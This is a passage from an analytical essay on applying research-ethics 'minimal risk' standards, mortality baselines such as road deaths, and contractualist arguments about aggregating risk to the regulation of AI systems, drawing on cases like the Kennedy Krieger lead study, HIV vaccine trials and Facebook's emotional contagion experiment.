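| Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) | Routine examinations "of such persons" | The participants' |
| Canada | The parts of everyday life "that relate to the research" | The participants' |
| Australia | Daily life | Not specified |
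| Nepal, United States | Daily life or routine examinations | Not specified |
| South African Medical Research Council | Daily life "in a stable society" | People in a stable society |

South Africa's is the only wording in the table meant to exclude dangerous lives. Wendler presents it as an answer to the worry that children in war-torn areas could be exposed to enormous risks for the benefit of others. The wording deals with war, but a country with a settled government can still have terrible roads or a severe epidemic. A committee would have to decide whether such a society counts as stable.

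By 2016 CIOMS had changed its position and, in guidelines written with the World Health Organization, told committees to compare research risks with those of an average, normal, healthy individual. As Różyńska reports, it warned against exposing people to greater research risks merely because they are poor or live in a dangerous environment, and gave poor road safety as an example. A looser limit on AI risk for people with more dangerous commutes would do what CIOMS warned against.

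The European Union has moved the other way, perhaps through bad drafting. Its clinical trials regulation, in force since January 2022, requires that a trial offering a child no direct benefit pose only minimal risk and burden "in comparison with the standard treatment of the minor's condition". Różyńska finds three possible meanings in this phrase. If the standard treatment for a child's cancer carries a 5% chance of serious harm, the trial's risk might have to be about 5%, far below 5%, or at most slightly above 5%. In 2017 an expert group advising on the regulation preferred the first meaning. But under all three, a more dangerous treatment permits a more dangerous trial, so researchers may expose a child with cancer to more risk than a child with a mild rash.

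Różyńska's best argument against this is that patients accept a treatment's dangers for the sake of its benefits to them, which resembles Binik's argument against check-ups. The regulation also has practical problems, because it gives no answer if the children are healthy, if their illness has no standard treatment, or if two hospitals in the same trial treat it differently.

She proposes dropping the comparison. In her view, a trial poses minimal risk if serious or moderate harm is at most very unlikely and the researchers have adequately reduced the chance of small, temporary harm. She deliberately puts no number on "very unlikely" and would add a list of examples, such as saliva samples and heart tracings. This avoids the relativity objection. But the definition works because doctors have long experience of these procedures, and a regulator who used it for AI would still have to decide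 what "very unlikely" means.

### Lead paint in Baltimore

In *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001), the Court of Appeals of Maryland considered a case about children whose daily lives were already dangerous. Lead paint was common in Baltimore's older rental housing. Young children swallow dust from the paint, which can harm their growth, behaviour and intellectual development. Removing the hazard completely sometimes cost more than the house was worth, and some landlords abandoned their buildings. Kennedy Krieger, a research institute associated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted to find out whether cheaper repairs would work.

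The study, which began in 1993, was to cover 125 houses in five equal groups. Three groups of houses had lead hazards and received different levels of repair, costing up to $1,650, $3,500 and about $7,000. The two comparison groups were houses that had already had full lead removal and modern houses presumed never to have contained lead paint. Over two years, the researchers would measure lead in the dust and in the blood of the young children living there. They helped landlords get public grants or loans for the repairs and encouraged them to rent to families with small children.

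Ericka Grimes was a baby when her mother agreed to take part in March 1993. Dust samples taken that month showed "hot spots" of lead, but the institute didn't tell her mother until December. Ericka's blood lead was in the normal range in April, at no more than 9 micrograms per decilitre, but had risen to 32 by September. Her house had apparently already had full lead removal. Another child, Myron Higgins, moved with his family into a partly repaired house in May 1994. A vacuum test that month found high levels of lead, but the institute's letter to his mother in June reported only the lower results of a different test. She learned of the high levels in September, after Myron's blood had shown raised lead.

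Both mothers sued for negligence. The trial courts dismissed the cases, ruling that the researchers owed the children no legal duty. The Court of Appeals of Maryland reversed those decisions and sent the cases back, holding that researchers normally do have such duties. It also wrote that there "clearly was more than a minimal risk involved", and that a parent cannot consent to research that offers a child no treatment and carries "any risk" to the child's health. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005) reports that Johns Hopkins and two university associations asked the court to reconsider, and that the court refused but explained that it had meant risk "beyond the minimal kind of risk that is inherent in any endeavor".

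The institute had a good case on the relative reading. About 95% of Baltimore's private low-income housing contained lead paint, according to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, so lead was part of daily life for many poor children. The institute's lawyer told the judges that "There's a risk with everything we do", and that the researchers had gone into homes in disrepair and improved them. The study fails on the absolute reading, because an average child in a safe home doesn't live with lead dust. The court's conclusion fits that reading better. The judges also remarked that the children of middle-class or rich parents apparently weren't involved.

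However, the institute could defend itself in two ways. It could argue that these children lived with lead anyway, which uses their misfortune to justify the risk. Or it could argue that they would have lived with more lead without the study. The second argument is much better because it is based on comparing the options that were really available, as Hansson recommends, but it depends on where each family would otherwise have lived. Myron's mother was looking for a home when she found the house in a newspaper advertisement, and her next choice might have been better or worse.

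The court had little evidence on such questions because there had been no trial. Judge Raker agreed that the cases should go back but refused to join the finding of more than minimal risk, which she thought a jury should decide. Pollak, in the *Journal of Health Care Law & Policy*, objects that the court condemned the study on a very incomplete record. Supporters of a single standard also disagreed about the ruling. According to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, Ross and other critics thought it would forbid valuable research, while others, including Kopelman and Nelson, thought lead studies could continue with some changes.

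AI developers can use both of the institute's arguments. A company might say that people in some country already suffer a lot of online fraud, so a little more is acceptable. This is the relative reading again, and better evidence wouldn't improve the argument. The company might also say that without its model, criminals would use a rival's model and do just as much damage. That is a claim about marginal risk, and the company would need evidence for it.

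### HIV vaccine trials in South Africa

The strongest argument for the relative reading comes from research that people in danger badly need. In 2006, South Africa had more than six million people with HIV, more than any other country. In *Enrolling Adolescents in Research on HIV and Other Sensitive Issues* (2006), Singh, Abdool Karim and colleagues wrote that the epidemic was growing fastest among teenagers, especially girls, and that a vaccine would have to reach them before they first had sex.

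The Phambili trial tested an HIV vaccine made by Merck on 801 adults at five South African sites between January and September 2007. According to *Predictors of HVTN 503 MRK-AD5 HIV-1 gag/pol/nef Vaccine Induced Immune Responses*, participants had to be healthy, free of HIV, aged 18 to 35 and recently sexually active. The vaccine produced an immune response, but an interim analysis found that it didn't work.

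Researchers also wanted to test HIV vaccines on younger people. In *Enrolling adolescents in HIV vaccine trials* (2007), Slack, Strode and colleagues expected a trial of 16- to 18-year-olds at high risk of infection to start in late 2007, and an early safety trial of 12- to 15-year-olds at low risk to follow in 2008. They argued that teenagers should be among the main beneficiaries of a vaccine, and that regulators could not license one for them without knowing whether it was safe at their age, what dose they needed and how their immune systems responded. They feared that delay would prolong the epidemic. In the United States, the lack of a clear plan to vaccinate children and adolescents had slowed the control of hepatitis B.

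Most South African guidelines allowed research without direct benefit to participants only if it posed no more than a minor increase over everyday risk. The limit therefore depended on whether everyday risk included the danger of HIV in South Africa. If the standard was the everyday risk of an average teenager in a country with little HIV, a committee might reject a vaccine trial that South African teenagers needed, and a rule meant to prevent their exploitation could leave them without a vaccine.

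Partly for this reason, some bioethicists defended a relative standard, using an adolescent HIV vaccine trial in South Africa as their example. They thought the usual ethical objections were weaker than most of their colleagues believed. Their proposal was narrower than the relative reading that Kopelman attacked. It concerned risks from people's surroundings and set conditions, such as a scientific need to do the research in that community. Researchers could consider cost only when choosing among communities that already met the conditions.

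These conditions answer part of the charge of exploitation, since an investigator could no longer go to a dangerous place just because its residents were used to danger. But the conditions seem to justify the trial more than the comparison with daily risk does. Living among people with HIV doesn't make an injection's side effects any milder. If the trial is acceptable, it is because South African teenagers need a vaccine and researchers cannot learn what they need to know elsewhere.

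A relative standard also has to specify whether the baseline is daily life in the participant's community or the participant's own daily life. The planned safety trial would have enrolled young people who had never had sex or had not had sex for six months. They were at low risk of HIV, although it was common in their community. A community baseline could allow researchers to expose a cautious 13-year-old to more risk because of what her neighbours do. But using her own life as the baseline would remove most of the relative standard's advantage for this trial.

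In 2011 Nelson drew the opposite lesson from Phambili, calling a relative interpretation unnecessary and potentially harmful to children. It would be unnecessary if a committee could approve such trials on other grounds. This is plausible for the older teenagers, because a vaccine that might protect them offers a prospect of direct benefit, and most of the South African guidelines set no fixed limit on risks that the benefits justify. It is less plausible for the early safety trial, whose participants could expect little protection.

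### The same AI system in two countries

A medical trial has a place and a list of participants, so a committee can at least find out whose daily life is relevant. The effects of an AI system can cross borders. In a safe country, road accidents might kill 2 people in every 100,000 each year, and in a dangerous one they might kill 30. These figures are illustrative, but national road death rates do differ this widely.

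If each country's regulator permitted AI risk up to the risk of death on its own roads, the safe country would accept a yearly chance of death from AI of 2 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000. The dangerous country would accept 30 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3,300. People who already face fifteen times the risk on the roads could therefore be exposed to fifteen times the risk from AI.

Suppose next that a company plans to release a model that would expose everyone in both countries to a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000, perhaps because a terrorist could use it to start a pandemic. This risk is well below the dangerous country's limit but five times the safe country's limit. Releasing the model only in the dangerous country would not protect people in the safe one, because a pandemic would spread across the border. The two countries therefore need a single limit for harms that can spread between them.

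They could use an average. If the safe country has 50 million people and the dangerous one 150 million, the average road risk per 100,000 people is:

(50 × 2 + 150 × 30) / 200 = 23.

The model would then pass. People in the safe country would face five times the AI risk that their own roads would justify, because the other country's roads are dangerous. People in the dangerous country would have a stricter limit than before, but it would still depend mostly on the danger of their own roads. A worldwide average would have the same problem on a larger scale.

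### Can one reference group serve the whole world?

A supporter of the absolute reading would apply the safe country's limit of 2 in 100,000 everywhere. This is the obvious extension of the position CIOMS and the American advisory bodies reached, and the best version of an everyday baseline for a global technology. Nobody would face more AI risk because their roads, homes or hospitals were dangerous.

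People in poorer countries might still object, for much the same reason as the defenders of the HIV trials. Suppose a medical AI system makes more mistakes than a good doctor but far fewer than people make in a village with no doctor. A limit based on life in a rich country might keep the system out of the village, where it would save lives.

Wendler's treatment of medical research suggests an answer. If a procedure might benefit the participants, the committee first compares it with the alternatives they have, which may be much worse in a poor country. It compares the procedure with the daily life of average children only if the benefits don't make up for all of the risk. Similarly, if a patient uses the medical system because there is no doctor, a regulator could compare the system with the care available in the village. The regulator could reserve the safe-country limit for risks that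 AI imposes on people without enough benefit to compensate them, such as the risk to a bystander whom a cyberattack might kill. That limit would be the same in every country.

This is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the safe country. Even among countries with good roads, one may have twice the death rate of another, so choosing it would double the permitted AI risk. Risk also varies with age and health within a country. In medicine, national regulators and bodies such as CIOMS choose the reference group, and local committees apply it. An AI company would have a motive to choose people who live dangerously. A single government could choose for its own citizens, but it would also be deciding how much risk to impose on foreigners who had no vote.

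An international body would have a better claim to decide whose daily life counts, provided that the countries most exposed to the risk had a real say. Its members would probably disagree about which society was safe enough to serve as the model, since a stricter choice might delay useful products and a looser one might lead to more deaths. To agree, they would have to discuss how much danger people should have to accept from AI, and in return for what. If they could settle that, they could set the limit directly, without using figures on everyday risks such as road deaths.

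## Mortality statistics and what they become across whole populations

A body that had agreed whose daily life should set the limit would still need data on how dangerous that life is. Its members could not rely on intuition because, as Wendler points out, people make systematic errors when they estimate risks from their own impressions.

### Car trips, basketball and the micromort

Wendler, Belsky, Thompson and colleagues (2005) collected such data in *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They used injury and death statistics to estimate the risk each time an average, healthy American child does an ordinary activity. Car trips carried the highest risk of death, at about 0.06 deaths per million average trips for children aged 14 and under and about 0.4 per million for teenagers aged 15 to 19. For riskier trips that the researchers still considered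 ordinary, both figures were ten times higher.

Sport caused the most injuries. For every million times someone aged 15 to 19 played basketball, about 1,900 players were hurt, of whom about 180 broke a bone and 58 were permanently disabled.

These figures can support opposite conclusions. A review board that rejects a study with a one-in-a-million chance of death is rejecting a lower risk than many teenagers face in daily life. Lanphear, Paulson and Beirne (2006), in *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards*, likewise note that daily life is typically riskier than what boards allow. But 58 disabilities per million games is about 1 in 17,000, and few parents would want researchers to expose a healthy child to that risk for the sake of other people. Wendler and his colleagues acknowledged that boards may often be too cautious and that the standard itself may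 sometimes protect children too little.

Risk analysts often express such figures in micromorts, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. A skydive carries a risk of about 8 micromorts, and a day of skiing in the United States about 0.7. The average American in 2010 faced about 22 micromorts a day from all causes, or 8,000 a year, mostly from disease and old age.

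For road deaths, the best recent figures are in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency. It estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. With a population of about 340 million, the risk per person is

36,640 / 340,000,000 ≈ 0.000108,

which is 108 micromorts a year, or about 1 in 9,300. An everyday baseline that counted all causes of death would therefore be more than seventy times looser than one based on the roads.

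Traffic deaths have continued to fall. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the toll for the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, about 4% lower than a year earlier. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council, a charity that counts deaths slightly differently, reports that deaths per mile fell 3.4% in the first half of the year. But deaths per mile rose by about a fifth between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began. A limit on AI risk tied to that rate would have loosened by the same proportion, though nobody had decided that people should accept more danger.

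### Trips, hours, years and lifetimes

A comparison between two risks can come out differently depending on the unit. British figures for the 1990s show this for cars and aircraft:

| Deaths per billion | Car | Air | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 3.1 | 0.05 | Car, about 60 times |
| Hours | 130 | 30.8 | Car, about 4 times |
| Journeys | 40 | 117 | Air, about 3 times |

All three rows are correct. Flights are long and much of their danger comes at take-off and landing, so flying looks very safe per kilometre and rather less safe per journey. The per-kilometre figure is more useful for choosing how to get from London to Edinburgh, since the distance is roughly the same either way, while the per-journey figure is more useful for deciding whether to take one more trip of the usual kind.

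The period over which a risk is measured matters just as much. Around 2000, an American had about a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on a single trip, by any means of transport. The risk of dying on the roads is now about 1 in 9,300 over a year and, at that rate, roughly 1 in 120 over an 80-year life. Many people would call the first figure negligible and the last alarming, although they describe much the same behaviour.

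A company that wanted to make its AI system look safe could therefore compare the system's risk per conversation with the risk of driving over a lifetime. That trick is easy to spot, but choosing the right unit for the worst harms is harder. People are exposed to the risk of an engineered pandemic all the time, whether or not they use AI, so a period such as a year makes more sense than a count of uses.

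Even a yearly figure for driving needs care. Suppose the commuter drives 15 miles each way, 240 days a year. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, her 7,200 miles come to about 79 micromorts. But the rate counts everyone who dies in a crash, including passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars, so part of that figure is risk she imposes on others. The figure also varies by state. By NHTSA's estimates, the same mileage would come to 34 micromorts in Rhode Island and 114 in New Mexico.

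### One in 10,000 a year

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published in December 2025, uses driving as a yardstick. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI under present conditions. The writer used to assess risks for ExxonMobil and explains how oil and gas companies do it. They place each hazard on a grid by its yearly likelihood and the severity of its consequences. They must then reduce the hazards in the worst areas of the grid or stop the work.

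According to the essay, well-run American companies routinely accept a yearly risk from a single source of up to, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. As a "sanity check", the engineer compares this with the average American's risk of dying in a car crash and finds the two about equal. The engineer concludes that someone who drives to work accepts a similar risk to a worker in a well-run refinery.

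The 2025 road deaths confirm the figure for driving. The comparison is inexact, though, because the refinery figure is the chance that one hazard kills somebody, while the road figure is the chance that all crashes together kill one given person. Imagine a refinery with 500 workers and 1,000 hazards, each with a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one worker. The refinery would average one death every ten years, and each worker's yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000, about twice the risk on the roads. With only 100 hazards, each worker's risk would be 1 in 50,000. According to a footnote in the essay, the comparison leaves out factors such as the effects of adding risks together and dividing them among many workers.

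That simplification is reasonable for a rough check on a refinery but would be a serious mistake for AI, and the engineer doesn't propose 1 in 10,000 as a limit for AI. The essay stresses that accepting this chance of one death on site is very different from accepting the same chance of poisoning nearby cities. Industries that could cause such disasters do much longer assessments and add several layers of protection, and in some of these industries regulators set stricter limits for large accidents.

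For AI, the essay draws a comparison with Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Before they had done the calculations, Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability was above 3 in a million. Still, people could easily apply the slogan "no more dangerous than driving" to AI, so we should work out what a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow if a regulator applied it to everyone alive.

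### From one commuter to 8.2 billion people

Suppose a regulator lets an AI developer expose each of the world's 8.2 billion people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The outcome depends on whether the deaths would be independent of each other or happen together.

If they are independent, like most road deaths, the expected number is

8,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 820,000 a year.

That is about two thirds of the 1.2 million road deaths that the World Health Organization estimates occur worldwide each year. A regulator who allowed it would let one company cause deaths on the scale of a global public health crisis, even though no individual would face more than an ordinary American's road risk.

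If everyone shares one fate, the same permission means a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

If ten developers each claim the same allowance and their risks are independent, their combined risk over the century is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Yet each developer could still truthfully tell the commuter that its product was no more dangerous to her than driving.

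These sums rest on simplifying assumptions. The yearly risk might fall as safety methods improve, or rise as AI systems become more capable. Developers who copy one another's methods may share the same flaws, which would make their combined risk less than the sum of their separate risks. Many outcomes also lie between scattered deaths and extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would need to eliminate virtually all humans, across very different environments, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An AI-enabled pandemic that killed a billion people would be the worst disaster in history but would fall far short of extinction.

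The basic problem remains that a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people are exposed or how many companies use the limit. A regulator could address the number of companies by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it among them. With ten developers, each would get 1 in 100,000. But a total of 1 in 10,000 a year would still allow a 1% chance of extinction per century, over 3,000 times the risk that Compton was willing to take once.

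### Why equal expected deaths can differ in importance

The two outcomes have the same expected number of deaths, 820,000 a year, but there are good reasons to treat them differently.

One difference between scattered deaths and extinction is that scattered deaths leave people who can respond to them. If an AI system killed 820,000 people in its first year, doctors and statisticians would probably notice, and governments could withdraw it so that the deaths didn't continue at that rate for a century. Courts could order the company to compensate the families.

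Another reason is the loss of future people. About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years with as many births each year, extinction now would prevent 130 billion lives. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the expected loss is 13 million of those lives, compared with 820,000 deaths among people now alive. The thousand years is only an example, and a longer future would make the difference larger.

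Many philosophers reject this calculation, arguing that a person who never exists loses nothing. They can still see extinction as especially bad for people now alive, who would lose their own lives, their children and the future of everything they care about. But they see a smaller difference between the two cases, and someone who cared only about how many people die would see none.

The shared risk has one advantage, which is that it kills nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000, while the scattered deaths are practically certain to happen. A government choosing for a single year might therefore prefer the shared risk, but it should reject that risk if it expects to face the same choice every year, because the small chances add up and it cannot recover from even one such disaster.

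### Each person's prospects or the total

A defender of an everyday baseline could appeal to moral philosophers who think it is right to judge a risk by each person's chance of harm, however many people face it.

They start from contractualism, a theory T. M. Scanlon developed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes it as the view that an action is right if and only if one can justify it to every person. Contractualists compare individuals' possible complaints without adding them together. If you can either save Ann's life or spare any number of strangers a mild headache, you should save Ann, because no single stranger has a complaint as strong as hers.

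When harm is uncertain, contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare. On the ex ante view ("before the event"), a complaint depends on a person's prospects when the decision is made, so someone who faces a small chance of death has only a small complaint. On the ex post view ("after the event"), the relevant complaint belongs to whoever ends up harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that will be.

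Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but permanently paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. If doctors use the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. The ex post view favours the first because paralysis in one leg is a lesser complaint than death.

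Frick argues for the second vaccine by asking what would be best for a single child:

1. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0.
2. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.
3. Someone who cared only about this child would choose the second vaccine.
4. The same is true of each of the million children.
5. Therefore the doctors can justify the second vaccine to every child, including those who will die.

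This argument is persuasive, but it relies on the benefit to each child, who would otherwise die of the virus. A developer might try to use it for AI. If the expected benefits of a system outweighed a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for every person, the developer could say that releasing it was in everyone's interest, however many people died in total. A developer who can show only that the risk is as small as the risk of driving cannot use the argument. Nor does the argument distinguish between 820,000 scattered deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, because each living person's risk of death is the same in both cases.

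The ex ante view is harder to defend when people's interests conflict. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because his claim to be saved from certain death is much stronger than any other miner's claim to a 2-point reduction in risk. With 1,000 other miners, contractualism would still favor Jones, although reducing their risk would save about 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that this goes too far, and that other moral principles, such as concern for people's overall well-being, must supplement contractualism.

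Rüger thinks this concession leaves the theory with little role, because its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives an awkward answer. He also objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, slightly disfiguring those people for life. If you can see that Zeta is in the fatal box, Frick's view implies that you should save her. If the glass is painted over, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fatal box, and the view implies that you should let that person die, since this gives every hostage better prospects. Rüger cannot see why hiding who is in the box should make it right to let that person be killed.

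Fried (2011) objected to the opposite view before Frick's article appeared. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* argues that contractualist principles that refuse to trade off harms between people would rule out all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct. Almost anything that millions of people do, such as driving, will kill somebody, and that person's complaint is always stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Fried concludes that only principles that consider how many people are affected can regulate such conduct.

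*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) discusses a case with the same 1 in 10,000 risk. Eight million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them will be killed, 100 Texans face certain death, and you can remove the danger to only one group. Removing the risk to New York saves 800 people on average, but the most common versions of both the ex ante and ex post views favour the Texans. The ex ante view does so because each New Yorker's risk is tiny, and the ex post view does so because probably no New Yorker will die.

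Francis thinks both are mistaken and would protect the New Yorkers. He accepts that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but argues that a small risk of death is a risk of something just as serious as what the Texans face. Such risks should therefore count, and enough of them can outweigh a smaller number of certain deaths. In answer to Frick's concession, he argues that if concern for well-being can be spelled out so that it handles large numbers correctly without letting headaches outweigh deaths, the separate appeal to individual prospects seems unnecessary.

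The New York case shows that the usual contractualist views fit a shared catastrophe badly. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that a risk certain to have victims should take priority over one that may have none, even if the expected losses are equal. Applied to AI, this suggests that 820,000 scattered deaths are worse than a chance of extinction with the same expected toll, because the scattered risks are almost certain to have victims. That ranking ignores the permanence of extinction, which is the main reason to fear it.

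Some philosophers take a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, looks at public health, where helping the people most at risk can conflict with saving the most lives. He concludes that the ex ante view identifies something important but cannot be a complete ethics of risk. The most sensible lesson for AI seems to be that a regulator should limit both each person's risk and the total number of deaths. Otherwise, a company could sacrifice a few people for a large total benefit, or individually small risks could add up to an enormous number of deaths.

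### The background risk of extinction

If the commuter's baseline is the chance of dying on the road, humanity's might be the chance of dying out from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes or disease. A defender of everyday baselines could then say that AI should add no more extinction risk than these natural causes pose.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high it could be. Adding up known hazards would miss unknown ones, so they used the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is constant, written μ, the probability of surviving t years is

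P = e^(−μt).

A high rate makes such a long survival very unlikely. For example, with a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. The researchers ruled out rates that made our survival too improbable:

| Record of survival | How improbable survival must be to rule out a rate | Highest yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
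| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 |

A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 is ordinary for a driver. The same yearly risk of extinction from AI would therefore be higher than even the most cautious of these limits, and at least 87 times the natural risk if the last row is right.

This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species able to examine its own record would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect. When science could emerge by a chance step at any time, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. The bias became severe only when science was almost impossible to develop early. They consider that implausible,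 partly because some human groups developed art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before others did. The limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human species lasted.

The figures are upper limits, so the true natural risk may be far lower. They also cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so they exclude nuclear war and engineered diseases, which our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The researchers note that if just 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

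This raises the relativity objection for the whole species. A baseline that included present-day nuclear and biological dangers would allow much more AI risk than one based on nature alone, just as a baseline set by life in a dangerous neighbourhood would allow a riskier study. Using the natural rate prevents the dangers humanity has already created from raising the limit. But nobody chose or approved of the risk from asteroids, and governments try to deflect them. Adding an AI risk equal to the natural risk would also double the total. The natural rate is useful mainly as a check on claims that a proposed AI risk is small.

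### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 people

Large-scale exposure to small risks is already routine in software. In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, a paper on an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software hid some of their friends' posts from certain users' news feeds, choosing posts with positive words for some users and posts with negative words for others. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

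The effects were real but tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Nobody had asked the users about this particular study, and there was a public outcry when they found out.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, used the minimal-risk standard to defend the experiment in *Wired*. She argued that because Facebook constantly adjusts what its users see, a review board could plausibly decide that the study was no riskier than users' daily life on Facebook. The board could then waive consent if the other conditions were met.

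Her argument follows the wording of the rule, and the measured effects suggest that the average user came to no harm. But her argument uses the relative reading, which takes the daily lives of Facebook users as the baseline, and Facebook largely determined what their time on the site was like. A company that manipulated its users more aggressively every day could run more aggressive experiments and still call them minimal risk. AI developers could benefit in the same way, because once hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, the risks of chatbots become part of daily life. A new model would then count as minimal risk if it were not much more dangerous than the last.

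Rare harms also barely show up in the average. Suppose, as an example, that the experiment pushed 1 in 100,000 users into a serious depression. A board might overlook that risk, and a study with 100 participants would almost certainly not detect it. That rate would mean about seven people among 689,003 users, and 10,000 people if Facebook had applied the change to a billion users. The researchers wrote that small effects can matter on a network that large.

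### Suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

OpenAI published figures on a much graver matter in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate corresponds to

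800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

The number is shocking, but it is not enough to conclude that the product is to blame, because some people plan suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will tell the chatbot. We first need a base rate, meaning how common suicidal planning would be among similar people without the product.

A rough comparison is possible for the United States, where about 1.4% of adults reported in a 2023 government survey that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is nearly ten times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week. If every planner's crisis lasted a single week, only about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in a given week, a fifth of OpenAI's figure. If the average crisis lasted between five and six weeks, the two figures would match. The groups also differ, since ChatGPT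 has users around the world, who may be younger than the average adult. OpenAI looked for signs in conversations, whereas the survey asked people directly, and OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. So the comparison gives no clear reason to blame ChatGPT or to clear it.

About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, and the product had no effect on them, there would be about 72,000 such deaths a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Some of these people would have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died, so reports of such cases would appear even if ChatGPT were harmless. A transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a particular person's suicide could still be strong evidence about that death.

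A base rate doesn't excuse the company either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by just 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, though each user's annual risk would rise by only about 1 in a million, roughly the risk of three days on the road for an average American. If it lowered the rate by 1%, it would save as many. Counting worrying conversations can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would have to compare outcomes over time for similar people with and without the chatbot, or for users who received a new version at different times.

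## Studies of how reviewers judge the same risk differently

In American research ethics, thousands of boards each decide for themselves whether a study is riskier than daily life. The objection that they apply this limit inconsistently is fairly easy to test, because researchers can give many reviewers the same case and compare their answers.

### A telephone survey of 188 board chairs

Shah, Whittle and colleagues reported the best-known test in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004). In the summer of 2002, they telephoned the chairs of IRBs that reviewed research on children. Of 224 eligible chairs, 188 (84%) took part, and 80% of the participants had sat on a board for at least six years.

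The interviewers described eight procedures, some in several versions, and asked how risky each would be for healthy 11-year-olds if done purely for research. The chairs could answer "minimal risk", "a minor increase over minimal risk" or "more than a minor increase". The table gives the percentage who chose each answer for some of the procedures. The rows don't add up to 100 because chairs could also say they didn't know.

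| Procedure | Minimal | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81 | 17 | 1 |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48 | 35 | 9 |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| Allergy skin test | 23 | 43 | 27 |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 15 | 51 | 32 |
| One dose of a drug with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7 | 30 | 59 |
| Spinal tap without sedation | 2 | 16 | 78 |

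The chairs mostly agreed about the single blood draw and the spinal tap, but they agreed little about the procedures in between. The first column matters most, because minimal risk is the most allowed for healthy children who don't stand to benefit. For the MRI scan, 90 chairs chose minimal risk and 83 chose something higher. Two of these chairs picked at random would have disagreed about half the time on whether the scan exceeded minimal risk.

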